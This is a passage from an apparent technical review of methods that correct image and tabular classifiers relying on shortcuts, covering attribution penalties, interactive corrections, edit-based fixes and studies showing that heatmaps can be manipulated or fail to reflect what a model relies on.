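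Xu and colleagues avoid gradients altogether. They start with a classifier $w_1$ that uses the first factor and a full classifier $w$ that uses everything, and divide one by the other:

$$\Pr(Y = i \mid Z_2) \;\propto\; \Pr(Y = i)\,\frac{w(x)_i}{w_1(x)_i}.$$

This method needs no penalty strength. It works because, when factors are independent given the label, their evidence multiplies. With two equally common classes, if the full classifier gives odds of 12 to 1 for "bird" and the background alone gives 3 to 1, everything else must contribute 12/3, or 4 to 1.

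A full classifier is hard to get. On the collages, an ordinary network uses only the handwritten digit. If $w_1$ also uses only the digit, the division gives even odds for every image. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training the full classifier with gradient-based diversity methods. So their method complements simultaneous training more than it replaces it, and it is most useful to someone who already knows which factor to remove.

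### Working in a learned representation

If the problem is how factors combine to make pixels, one solution is to compare gradients outside pixel space. In the small counterexample, a classifier that received $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ directly would have a gradient along (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the penalty would work as intended. Ross and colleagues tried to achieve this with the autoencoder on dSprites. They expect the approach to work even if the representation distorts the factors, as long as it preserves the angles between them.

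This approach depends on how well the representation separates the factors. The autoencoder kept the two positions apart, and the models separated them, but it mixed up size and position, and the size model was correspondingly worse. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier argument that no method can learn to separate factors from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about them. A developer who doesn't know the factors also can't easily check whether a representation has separated them.

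The networks that supplied the features for BAR and PACS also provide a learned representation, though they were not trained to represent each factor with a separate number. They average each feature over the whole image, which at least prevents the models from dividing neighbouring pixels between them.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, first tried to train on data projected onto a learned approximation of the data manifold. This failed in their early experiments because the independence penalty was too hard to optimise under such a strict constraint. They replaced the constraint with another penalty,

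$$\big\| \operatorname{proj}(\nabla_x f(x)) - \nabla_x f(x) \big\|^2,$$

where $\operatorname{proj}$ keeps only the part of a gradient that points along the manifold. They learn this projection from unlabelled images, ideally including the kinds of image that the model will meet in use. The penalty then measures how much of the model's sensitivity goes to changes that natural images don't show.

The projection removes the two networks' slope of 10 on the pixel that is always black, so each network gets a penalty of 100. The penalty also discourages chessboard patterns, because natural images rarely vary in isolated pixels. This should leave fewer useless models in each collection, which would help with one aim of the 2022 method: using far fewer models than the 64 or 96 that worked best in 2021.

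It does not answer the objection from Xu and colleagues. In their counterexample, every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is a possible input, so every gradient lies along the manifold and the extra penalty is zero for all models. The projection can separate natural changes from unnatural ones, but a natural change may still alter the bird and the background together.

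## Correcting a model in rounds, and the shortcuts that take over

Neither the automatic mask nor simultaneous training distinguishes a good rule from a shortcut. The mask covers whatever the last model relied on most, whether that was the wings or the sky. A developer who wants a single model rather than a collection to choose from has to add knowledge that the training data lacks. The most direct way is to have a person choose what to mask.

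### A person marks the mistakes

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, call this explanatory interactive learning. Their algorithm, CAIPI, starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats four steps:

1. The program picks an example from the pool, usually one that the model is unsure about.
2. The user sees the example, the predicted label and a LIME attribution.
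3. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the attribution highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant parts.
4. The program adds the corrections to the training data and retrains the model.

The marks matter most when the model is right for the wrong reason, because a correct label gives the user nothing else to correct.

CAIPI turns each mark into counterexamples instead of penalising attributions. The counterexamples are copies of the example with the same label but different values in the marked part. If a user marks the sky in a photograph of a bird, the copies have other skies and the label "bird", and a model that relies on the sky will get some of them wrong. This also works for models without gradients.

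A network trained without corrections on pictures of clothes, each with a grey patch in one corner that revealed its label, reached 48% test accuracy. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three or five raised it to 85%, the same as an input-gradient penalty. Teso and Kersting also used the coloured squares from the 2017 paper, where the labels don't determine which of the two rules the user wants. Corrections moved a sparse linear classifier towards whichever rule they supported, but had little effect on a standard linear classifier, which could represent both rules at once.

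A program supplied all of these corrections, and it never missed a wrongly highlighted feature. Real users would presumably miss some. The only people in the study were 17 students, who made no corrections. They knew the correct rule for classifying some tiny black-and-white images and watched a model learn to classify them. The model's predictions were the same each time, but the attributions varied. Six students believed that the model had learned the rule when they saw no attributions, eleven when the attributions came to highlight the right pixels, and two when the attributions never did.

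### Diseased leaves on agar

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), a study of sugar beet disease by Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, is the best-known use of this approach on scientific data. They cut small discs from healthy leaves and from leaves infected with a fungus, placed them on agar (a nutrient jelly), and photographed them daily for five days with a hyperspectral camera, which recorded many wavelengths, including some outside the visible range. This gave 2,410 images, 504 of them of healthy discs. They put all the images of a given disc in either the training set or the test set, so a network could not score well by memorising discs.

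A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class). Schramowski and colleagues found this suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the network used the leaf to classify healthy samples but the agar to classify infected ones, even where the spots were visible. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently.

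A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. That one decision was enough to make a mask for every image, covering everything except the leaf. Schramowski and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights, penalizing gradients at its last convolutional layer instead of at its input.

They had no test images without the telltale agar, so they made some by replacing the background. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance.

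| Images | Background in the test images | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral | Original | 99 | 95 |
| Hyperspectral | Average of the backgrounds | 81 | 87 |
| Hyperspectral | Average of the whole images | 50 | 82 |
| Ordinary colour | Original | 89 | 87 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by four points on the original images and raised it on both altered sets, as expected if the network had stopped using a shortcut. The gain was six points or 32, depending on what replaced the agar. The heatmaps also moved onto the leaf, but this is weak evidence, because the penalty acted on much the same quantity the heatmaps show, and Schramowski and colleagues chose its strength by looking at them.

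The correction failed on ordinary colour images. The network never fully ignored the background at any penalty strength tried, from 0.1 to 1000. The paper attributes this to the missing wavelengths, since the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used light outside the visible range. Telling a network which rule to avoid therefore works only if the data contains a good enough alternative.

### What the corrections cost

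Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six ways of applying a user's corrections. Four penalise attributions on marked features, one (HINT) rewards attributions on relevant features, and one adds counterexamples. They tested all six on images of digits and clothes with a grey patch, and on photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches beside them. The last two columns show the results on the digits with faulty masks, which covered either only the top half of the patch or a strip that touched neither patch nor digit.

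| Method | Digits | Clothes | Skin lesions | Digits, half masks | Digits, irrelevant masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | – | – |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 98.5 | 82.2 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 74.7 |
| Influence-based penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 96.1 | 56.8 |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
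| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 96.6 | 83.0 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 85.6 | 79.2 |

Contextual decomposition scored 96.7% even with irrelevant masks, which had nothing to do with the shortcut. That is almost as high as its score with correct masks, so its gain on the digits can't come from the user's knowledge. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the method fails a sanity check. The plain input-gradient penalty did well with both correct and half masks and changed little with irrelevant ones.

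The input-gradient penalty also needed masks for only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images to overcome the patch, while counterexamples needed considerably more. It could also repair a network that had already trained for 50 passes without correction. These results apply to a shortcut that someone has already noticed and can outline exactly. Friedrich and colleagues generated the masks from the known position of the patch, so the figures leave out the time a person would spend finding the patch.

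No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions. Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the marked area had above-average attributions. With the input-gradient penalty, this share fell from 33% to 17% on input-gradient maps but only from 64% to 59% on LIME maps. The corrected network's heatmaps also showed a shortcut they hadn't known about, the dark corners of some photographs.

### Letting the literature do the marking

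In *XAI-REFINE*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the person with an automated search of scientific papers. Their network predicts people's ages from brain scans, using how closely activity in each pair of 81 brain regions is related. They used 1,297 scans of 613 people aged about 50 to 84.

In each round, Qiao and colleagues first train the network from several random seeds and measure how it behaves, for example how its predicted age responds to a particular connection. They keep only findings that recur across seeds and pass a separate test, such as changing the input and checking the response. For each finding, a program writes a neutral question, such as how a connection changes with age in people aged 60 to 80. A literature agent answers the question from published studies without seeing what the network has learned, which makes the agent less likely to look for evidence that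 confirms the finding.

Another program turns the answer into a range of acceptable values and sets the target to the point in that range nearest the network's current value. If the network's predicted age rises by 0.12 units with a connection and the studies support only a zero or negative relation, the target is 0. If the agent finds no applicable evidence, the range includes every value, so the target is the network's current value. Retraining then penalises the network's distance from the targets.

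The retrained network replaces the old one only if it meets three conditions on validation data:

1. Its prediction error has not risen by more than a set tolerance.
2. The targeted behaviours have moved towards their targets by at least a set amount, and have done so across several seeds.
3. Its other measured behaviours have not changed by more than a set tolerance.

The third condition guards against one shortcut replacing another, but it can only detect changes in behaviours that someone thought to measure. The first condition can reject a good correction, because a model that stops using a shortcut may make more errors on validation data that still contains it. With a tolerance of three points, the first condition would have rejected the corrected leaf network.

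Qiao and colleagues ran nine rounds and kept the network from the sixth, because the last three did not improve the validation results. The average error on test scans fell from 4.54 to 4.38 years. When they applied the same kinds of constraint to randomly chosen targets, the error fell to 4.46 years, a drop about half as large, so some of the gain probably did not come from the literature. The targeted behaviours are better evidence for the method, because 84% of them moved in the intended direction with the full method, compared with 53% with random targets.

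The marking was imperfect. One reviewer checked 37 of the literature records and judged 32 of the resulting revisions admissible. The most common problem was that evidence about a broad group of connections had become a constraint on a specific one.

The three ways of marking differ in what they can discover. The automatic mask from find-another-explanation needs no annotation and can turn up a rule that nobody has thought of, but it penalises good rules along with bad ones. A person can spare the good rules, but will correct only the mistakes that show up in the attribution and that they recognise as wrong. The literature search needs no annotator, but it takes several training runs per round and doesn't correct behaviour that published studies don't cover. That probably includes most shortcuts peculiar to one dataset, such as a hospital's metal token.

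### When the list is incomplete

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that developers have to know about a shortcut before they can mitigate it. They often know about only some of them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that mitigating one shortcut can make a model rely more on the others.

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. The task is to classify a car's body type as urban or country. Each image also has an urban or country background and a second object beside the car, and both usually match the car. The training set has 8,000 images, half of each body type. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which uses the same dataset, the object matches the car with a probability of 0.95.

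Because the images are composites, a tester can change the background or the object alone and measure how far accuracy falls. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) reran several methods on the dataset, including Just Train Twice, which trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the training images it got wrong. The method closed the accuracy gap for mismatched backgrounds but widened the gap for mismatched objects to 16.4 percentage points.

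A model can also rely on several shortcuts from the start. *MiMu* (2025) describes models trained on ImageNet-9 photographs in which the background, a watermark or both predicted the label. The background alone reduced accuracy the most, the watermark alone reduced it the least, and the two together had an effect in between. This suggests that adding the watermark made the models rely less on the background, so removing it could make them rely on the background more.

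### Why fixing one shortcut can make another worse

In practice, corrections may cover only some of the shortcuts, and some corrections may be wrong. Alavi's theory covers both cases. The method changes inputs instead of penalising attributions. A program edits each training image, for example by giving the car a new background, and keeps the label. A second program, the validator, checks that the edit has left the car intact.

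In the simplest version, an image has a core feature, such as the car's shape, and several shortcuts. Each agrees with the label with some probability $u$, independently of the others once the label is known. Its salience is

$$s = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

A shortcut is covered if the edits replace it at random, which removes its relation to the label. Alavi proves that a linear classifier trained on unlimited data gives each covered shortcut a weight of zero. For an image whose core feature agrees with the label, the evidence for the correct label is then

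$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{uncovered, agreeing}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\text{uncovered, disagreeing}} s_j,$$

and the classifier is right exactly when $M$ is positive.

Suppose the car's shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, the background 95% and the object 80%. Their saliences are 2.2, 2.9 and 1.4. The table gives $M$ for each kind of test image, and a negative $M$ means the classifier is wrong.

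| Covered by edits | Both shortcuts agree | Only background disagrees | Only object disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.8 | −2.1 |
| Object | 5.1 | −0.7 | 5.1 | −0.7 |
| Background | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Covering the object makes the classifier fail on images where only the background is misleading. Before the correction, the shape and the object together outweighed the background, 3.6 to 2.9. Afterwards only the shape counts against the background, and its 2.2 is too little. Yet the lowest number in the row rises from −2.1 to −0.7. Alavi proves that, in the linear model, covering another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on other groups.

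The background's weight stays the same after this correction, so the classifier relies on the background no more than before, but the object no longer happens to compensate for it. In the two-instrument example, by contrast, penalising $x_1$ raised the weight on $x_2$ from 0.15 to 0.65. A wider accuracy gap on UrbanCars could come from either cause. To tell which, a tester would have to change only the background and compare how far the model's output moves before and after the correction.

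The table also shows that order matters. Covering the background alone makes every group correct, since the shape (2.2) outweighs the object (1.4), while covering the object first fixes nothing and breaks one group. Alavi therefore recommends correcting the most salient shortcut first. To find it, the procedure applies each candidate edit and measures how much the model's logit changes on average. It covers the edit with the largest effect, retrains and measures again. It stops when no candidate changes the logit more than harmless edits do.

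Counting how often an edit changes the predicted label is less reliable. When several shortcuts point to the same label, changing any one of them may leave the prediction unchanged, so the test may detect none of them.

### Edits that damage the object

A validator sometimes accepts an edit that has changed the car itself. The image then shows the wrong kind of car for its label, which teaches the classifier to distrust the car's shape. Let $p$ be the probability that the core agrees with the label and $R$ the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. Every group stays correct as long as the share of such edits is below

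$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}.$$

If only the background is covered, $\sigma(R) = 0.8$ and the limit is $(0.9-0.8)/0.8$, or 12.5%. If the object is covered too, $\sigma(R) = 0.5$ and the limit is 50%. A developer who has covered most of the shortcuts can therefore tolerate a much worse validator.

The limit disappears if the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts predict the training labels perfectly and the classifier trains until it fits every example. A single bad edit can then make the classifier ignore the core feature completely. In one of Alavi's simulations, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. Weight decay restored some tolerance of bad edits.

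### How the theory fared on images

Alavi tested deep networks on photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network reached 99.2% accuracy on similar images and 0% on the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

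Among the groups that still had an uncovered misleading shortcut, covering a helpful one lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. Of all the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the direction the theory predicts. The one prediction that failed was that further corrections would not affect groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered. These groups lost 8.5 points, mostly when Alavi covered the last shortcut. In those images, the network had misread the animal and had been getting the right answer from the remaining shortcut.

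When there were eight shortcuts and Alavi covered four of them, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four were misleading. Learning to ignore some shortcuts did not teach the network to ignore others. A developer who corrects every shortcut on a list may therefore get a model that does worse than the original wherever an unlisted shortcut fails.

The effect was smaller on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, where the background was one shortcut and a watermark was another. The network had already trained on ordinary photographs, so it probably recognised birds well enough to rely less on the shortcuts.

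| Covered by edits | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

With only the background covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits swapped in the wrong bird. Alavi's procedure therefore includes inspecting a sample of each type of edit before retraining and discarding types that often damage the object.

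On UrbanCars, the full procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for the best method that used shortcut labels. The edits behind this result came from the tools that built the dataset, which can swap a background perfectly. When an image-editing model made the edits instead, accuracy was only 72.0%, and on a set of celebrity portraits the procedure did slightly worse than ordinary training. The generated edits seldom damaged the object, but they often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits turned one type of background into the other.

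### What carries over to attribution penalties

In the linear model, an edit that randomises a shortcut and a penalty strong enough to hold its weight at zero give the same weights on the other features. This is because a randomised shortcut has no relation to the label, so the best weights on the other features are the ones a classifier would learn without it. Everything in the table of saliences, including the advice to start with the most salient shortcut, therefore also applies to a penalty mask that covers only some of the shortcuts.

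A weaker penalty leaves some weight on the marked shortcut. Alavi's closest test of this edited only half of the training inputs. The covered shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. So a mild penalty may cause less of the Whac-a-Mole effect simply because it corrects less.

This equivalence doesn't hold for deep networks. An input-gradient penalty constrains how the network responds to tiny changes in the training images, while an edit replaces the whole background, and the network is then trained on the edited image. Edits can also deal with a tint or a grating, which a mask can't isolate. Masks are easier to make, because the user only has to point out the shortcut, not produce a convincing image without it.

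The result on validators carries over least well. A bad edit gives the network an example with the wrong label, but a mask that strays onto the car only penalizes the network for using the car's features. One bad mask among thousands should do little damage, but masks that are consistently too large can do more, as the experiments with R4 showed.

### When a new shortcut is a failure

If the goal is one safe model, a correction that moves reliance from coloured patches to dark corners has failed, even if the attribution on the patches is zero. The developer should keep the old marks, add the new ones, retrain, and compare accuracy on every group they can test. They don't have to eliminate every shortcut. In the UrbanCars example, covering the background was enough, because the car's shape then outweighed the object.

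If the goal is to list the rules that a dataset supports, the dark corners are a finding, because they show that the photographs contain another regularity a classifier can use. A dermatologist or whoever collects the next batch of images would want to know about it. For this goal, the developer should keep both the model that relies on the corners and the earlier one that relied on the patches, and continue the rounds even after the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts. Stopping once the background was covered would have produced a safe car classifier but left the object off the list.

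## Whether a changed attribution means a changed reliance

A penalty can change a model's attribution without changing what the model relies on. Every version of the method nevertheless depends on the assumption that a model with a different attribution predicts in a different way. A developer makes this assumption when keeping a model because its heatmap has moved to the dark corners. The loop treats a model as different when its largest gradients have moved, and simultaneous training treats models as different when their gradients are orthogonal. A person who corrects heatmaps also assumes that a better heatmap means a better rule.

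### A feature that matters where its gradient is zero

The dark and light patches are one example of how this can happen, and a simple formula shows how completely the penalty can fail. Suppose a marked feature $x$ is 1 in every photograph of a bird and −1 in every other photograph, and a classifier has the logit

$$z = 5 \cdot \operatorname{clip}(10x, -1, 1),$$

where clip limits a number to the range from −1 to 1. At $x = 1$ the logit is 5 and the probability of "bird" is 0.993. At $x = -1$ the logit is −5 and the probability is 0.007. The logit rises steeply, with a slope of 50, between $x = -0.1$ and $x = 0.1$, and is flat everywhere else.

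The gradients of both the probabilities and the log-probabilities are zero at every training example, so the attribution penalty is zero at any strength. The cross-entropy is only about 0.007 per example, so retraining could lower the loss very little. Yet changing $x$ from 1 to −1 changes the label every time.

A network can compute this function with only two ordinary hidden units. Whether penalised training tends to produce such steps probably depends on the dataset. Ghitu and colleagues altered the shortcut features and measured the average change in output. The plain input-gradient penalty reduced this change from 497 to 4.35 on digits with a patch, but increased it from 4,011 to 4,520 on plant leaves.

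### Models trained to give misleading attributions

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained networks to have misleading heatmaps. They fine-tuned three image networks pretrained on ImageNet, adding a penalty on the heatmap to the cross-entropy loss. One version penalised the attributions of the pixels that had originally scored highest.

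Heo and colleagues' method is very close to the second round of find-another-explanation, which also penalises whatever the previous model's attributions highlighted. However, they started from the trained network's weights, whereas find-another-explanation trains a new model. They also penalised attributions from Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes a prediction's score backwards through the layers) instead of input gradients.

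This version lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. When the penalty acted on Grad-CAM, at least 96% of 10,000 validation images met the criterion for a successfully altered heatmap. Heo and colleagues then tested one of the altered networks by removing pixels in order of importance. Removing them in the original heatmap's order damaged its predictions almost exactly as much as it damaged the original network's, while using the new heatmap's order did less damage than removing pixels at random. The network still relied on the old pixels, although a developer looking at the heatmaps would have counted the network as a second explanation.

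A second attribution method sometimes reveals the problem. After this manipulation of Grad-CAM, late-layer gradient heatmaps met the criterion on fewer than 4% of images. But when Heo and colleagues moved one network's Grad-CAM heatmaps to the edges of the images, its gradient heatmaps also moved there on 92% of images.

Gradients averaged over several noisy copies of the input were harder to manipulate, and manipulating them lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10%. The step function above may explain why. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the average gradient at $x = 1$ is about 1.1, because some copies land on the steep part. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is about 0.0002, so the noise has to be large enough to reach the step.

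Heo and colleagues give the example of a developer who finds that an income classifier uses race and sex, and trains it to hide this from a regulator. A developer who penalised attributions on race and sex in good faith would run much the same training.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that misleading models exist for any classifier whose data fill only a small part of the input space. Suppose realistic images vary in $d$ directions, far fewer than the number of pixels $D$. Then for any target heatmap, another classifier gives the same output on every realistic image, but its gradients match a suitably scaled version of the target with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. This is possible because the training data don't constrain the slopes in the other directions, as with the corner pixels that are always black. Anders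 and colleagues also trained networks whose heatmaps showed the number 42 for every image, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

Their simplest example is a credit model with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. They add a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero, adding 1,000 times this quantity to the logit changes no prediction, but it changes the weights to 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes.

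A penalty on gender would still work here, because the weight on gender has not changed. But the loop's automatic mask would fail. With a cutoff of 0.67, it would mark only taxes, even though gender still dominates the decisions.

These results show that misleading models are possible, but not how often ordinary penalised training produces them. A network that starts from new weights has no old rule to preserve, so learning another one may be easier. On the flowers and the grey swatches, tests on altered data showed that reliance had changed. Still, Heo and colleagues used the same kind of loss as the loop, so a small attribution on the marked features is weak evidence that the model ignores them.

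Anders and colleagues propose projecting the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary, which removes most of the manipulation. Estimating those directions for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four GPUs. Projection can't help with the step function, whose gradient is already zero. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) still lists sensitivity to changes in a model's parameters as a weakness of gradient attributions. It notes that smoother activation functions can reduce performance and that explicit penalties on curvature are hard to scale.

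### Scoring the attribution

One can check whether the features that attributions highlight predict the model's outputs, instead of repairing the attributions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) does this with a metric called AXE. For each example, AXE takes the few features with the largest attributions and finds the real examples with the most similar values of those features. It then guesses the model's output on the example from the model's outputs on these neighbours. The score is the share of correct guesses. AXE creates no artificial inputs, so a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can't affect the score.

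Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models built to mislead LIME or SHAP, a method that scores features by their average effect when added in different combinations. Each model used race or gender on realistic inputs, but switched to harmless features on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates. AXE gave the highest score to the correct explanation in all ten cases. For one model trained on credit data, for example, AXE scored the explanation based on gender 1.00 and the one based on the harmless feature 0.68. Two metrics that change features and measure the effect on the output did worse, with one failing in three cases and the other in seven.

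None of these models came from an attribution penalty. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. If the sky and the wings both match the label in every photograph, the sky will predict the outputs of a model that uses only the wings. Determining which one the model uses requires examples where only one of them matches the label, and a developer who has such examples can test reliance directly.

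### Changing the features themselves

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model relies on from what its internal layers merely encode. A tester can measure reliance directly by shuffling a feature's values across test examples, as Shah and colleagues did, which keeps each value realistic. A tester can also swap values between examples of different classes, or remove the feature by setting it to a neutral value.

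All three tests detect the step function. If the classes are equally common, shuffling $x$ lowers accuracy from 100% to about 50%, and swapping it between classes lowers accuracy to zero. Setting $x$ to zero gives every example a probability of 0.5.

In the example with two noisy instruments, shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error by $2w_1(1-w_2)$, and shuffling $x_2$ raises it by $2w_2(1-w_1)$. The table gives both increases for the three models from the loop.

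| Model | Rise from shuffling $x_1$ | Rise from shuffling $x_2$ | Share due to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 95% |
| Round 2 | 0.02 | 1.25 | 2% |
| Round 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 51% |

The second model did switch instruments. The third uses both about equally, as the shares show, but all of its outputs are small, so the rise from shuffling $x_1$ is almost 90% smaller than in round one. Someone who looked only at that rise might think the model had mostly stopped using $x_1$. If nobody measures the other features, a penalty that makes a model less sensitive to everything can easily look as if it changed the model's rule.

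Intervention tests can mislead as well. A black square in place of a removed patch may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's reaction to it may have little to do with the patch. Changing one feature alone can also create an impossible example. In the manipulated credit model, raising income by 0.01 moves the logit by 4 if taxes are held fixed, but by only 0.001 if taxes change with income. The test therefore has to change features together if they always vary together.

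A shifted test set can avoid artificial inputs if someone has collected real examples in which the old relation fails. But lighting, cameras or the mix of cases may differ too, so a drop in accuracy may have another cause. Test sets like the collages, in which only one block still predicts the label, are more informative. Recording logits as well as labels, as in Alavi's procedure, also helps.

### Good heatmaps and bad predictions on X-rays

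Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether better attributions accompany better predictions on shifted data. Their synthetic task was to distinguish images with one cross from images with two. A box in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct answer in training and the wrong answer in testing.

They also built two tasks from real chest X-rays. For enlarged hearts, the shortcut was the medical centre that took the image, and the mask covered the edges. For pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, and the mask covered everything outside the boxes that experts had drawn around the disease. The shortcut matched the diagnosis in about 90% of training cases, and they reversed this relation in the validation and test sets.

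Viviano and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network from ten seeds with each of these methods:

- The input-gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues.
- GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits outside the region of interest.
- ActDiff, which penalises differences between the network's internal response to an image and its response to a copy with the outside pixels shuffled.
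- An adversarial method, which trains a second network to tell those responses apart and trains the classifier to prevent this.
- Training only on the shuffled copies.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the test set. "Overlap" is the area shared by the region of interest and the pixels with the largest input gradients, divided by the total area the two cover together.

| Method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
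|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff gave the best predictions even though its overlap was slightly lower than with ordinary training. GradMask had the best overlap, but its predictions were no better than chance. The ordinary network scored 0.20, so far below chance that it must have been following the reversed shortcut. So GradMask probably reduced reliance on the shortcut without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia.

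The input-gradient penalty hardly changed the overlap in either task, so it may have been too weak. Viviano and colleagues searched only penalty strengths up to 10, and this penalty has often needed much larger values, although the scale depends on the setup.

Overlap and accuracy rose together on the synthetic images, where the box was separate from the crosses. One exception was the network trained on shuffled copies. It predicted well, but its heatmap still highlighted the box, even though it never had the chance to learn the box as a shortcut.

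With real X-rays, the medical centre and the beam direction affect the whole image, including the region of interest. A network can therefore use the shortcut while its attributions stay inside that region. The overlap score also compares the heatmap with what an expert would use rather than what the network uses, so an accurate heatmap of a bad model gets a low score. The study is good evidence against judging a model by whether its heatmap looks medically sensible. It is weaker evidence on whether attributions measure reliance, and Viviano and colleagues note the small samples and large shifts.

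### Penalties that increase reliance on the shortcut

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies penalties on the weights of a linear model. These weights are also the model's input gradient, so an L2 penalty, which sums their squares, is an attribution penalty.

Hong and colleagues considered a developer who knows some of the good features and leaves them unpenalised. The developer can't tell the remaining good features from the shortcuts, so the penalty covers both. The synthetic data had two known good features, two unknown ones and one shortcut, which became random in the test set. To measure reliance, the researchers gave the shortcut 100 random values and calculated how much the model's output varied.

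When the shortcut was correlated only with the known features, every penalty worked. When it was correlated with the unknown ones, three common penalties (L1, L2 and a combination called EYE) increased reliance on it. These three also failed when the shortcut was a noisy copy of the label. Only a penalty based on each feature's causal effect succeeded in all three cases, but Hong and colleagues had set that effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which is much like giving the penalty a correct annotation mask.

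Hong and colleagues also state a proposition that an L2 penalty never increases the weight on a shortcut, but it conflicts with their own experiment. Their proof shows shrinkage along certain combinations of features, but each feature's weight need not shrink. In the two-instrument example, an equal penalty on both instruments with $\lambda = 1$ raises the weight on $x_2$ from 0.15 to 0.26. If $x_2$ were the shortcut, the penalty would have increased reliance on it. A mask that covers good features as well as shortcuts can therefore increase reliance on a shortcut, which matters for a loop whose mask grows every round.

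The penalties failed when Hong and colleagues applied them to the first layer of a neural network, even where they had worked in the linear model. One possible reason is that a network can make its first-layer weights ten times smaller and the next layer's ten times larger without changing any prediction. This rescaling does not affect input gradients, which multiply the weights of successive layers. It could affect Chak and Anderson's breast-cancer study, which ranked genes by their first-layer weights.

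Results on real data were mixed. The penalties worked on coloured digits at suitable strengths. On pairs of sentences in which a negation word revealed the answer, penalties strong enough to shrink the shortcut's weight also reduced accuracy. On hospital records with ten artificial shortcuts that closely tracked the length of stay, it was hard to remove the shortcuts at all with the penalties.

### How much models differ by chance

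Randomness in training alone can give two models different attributions, as it did in the pools of 100 networks that Apicella and colleagues trained. On tabular data, varying the initial weights usually had the largest effect, while on images it mattered less which source of randomness was varied. A loop that starts each round from new random weights therefore changes the attributions through both the penalty and the new weights.

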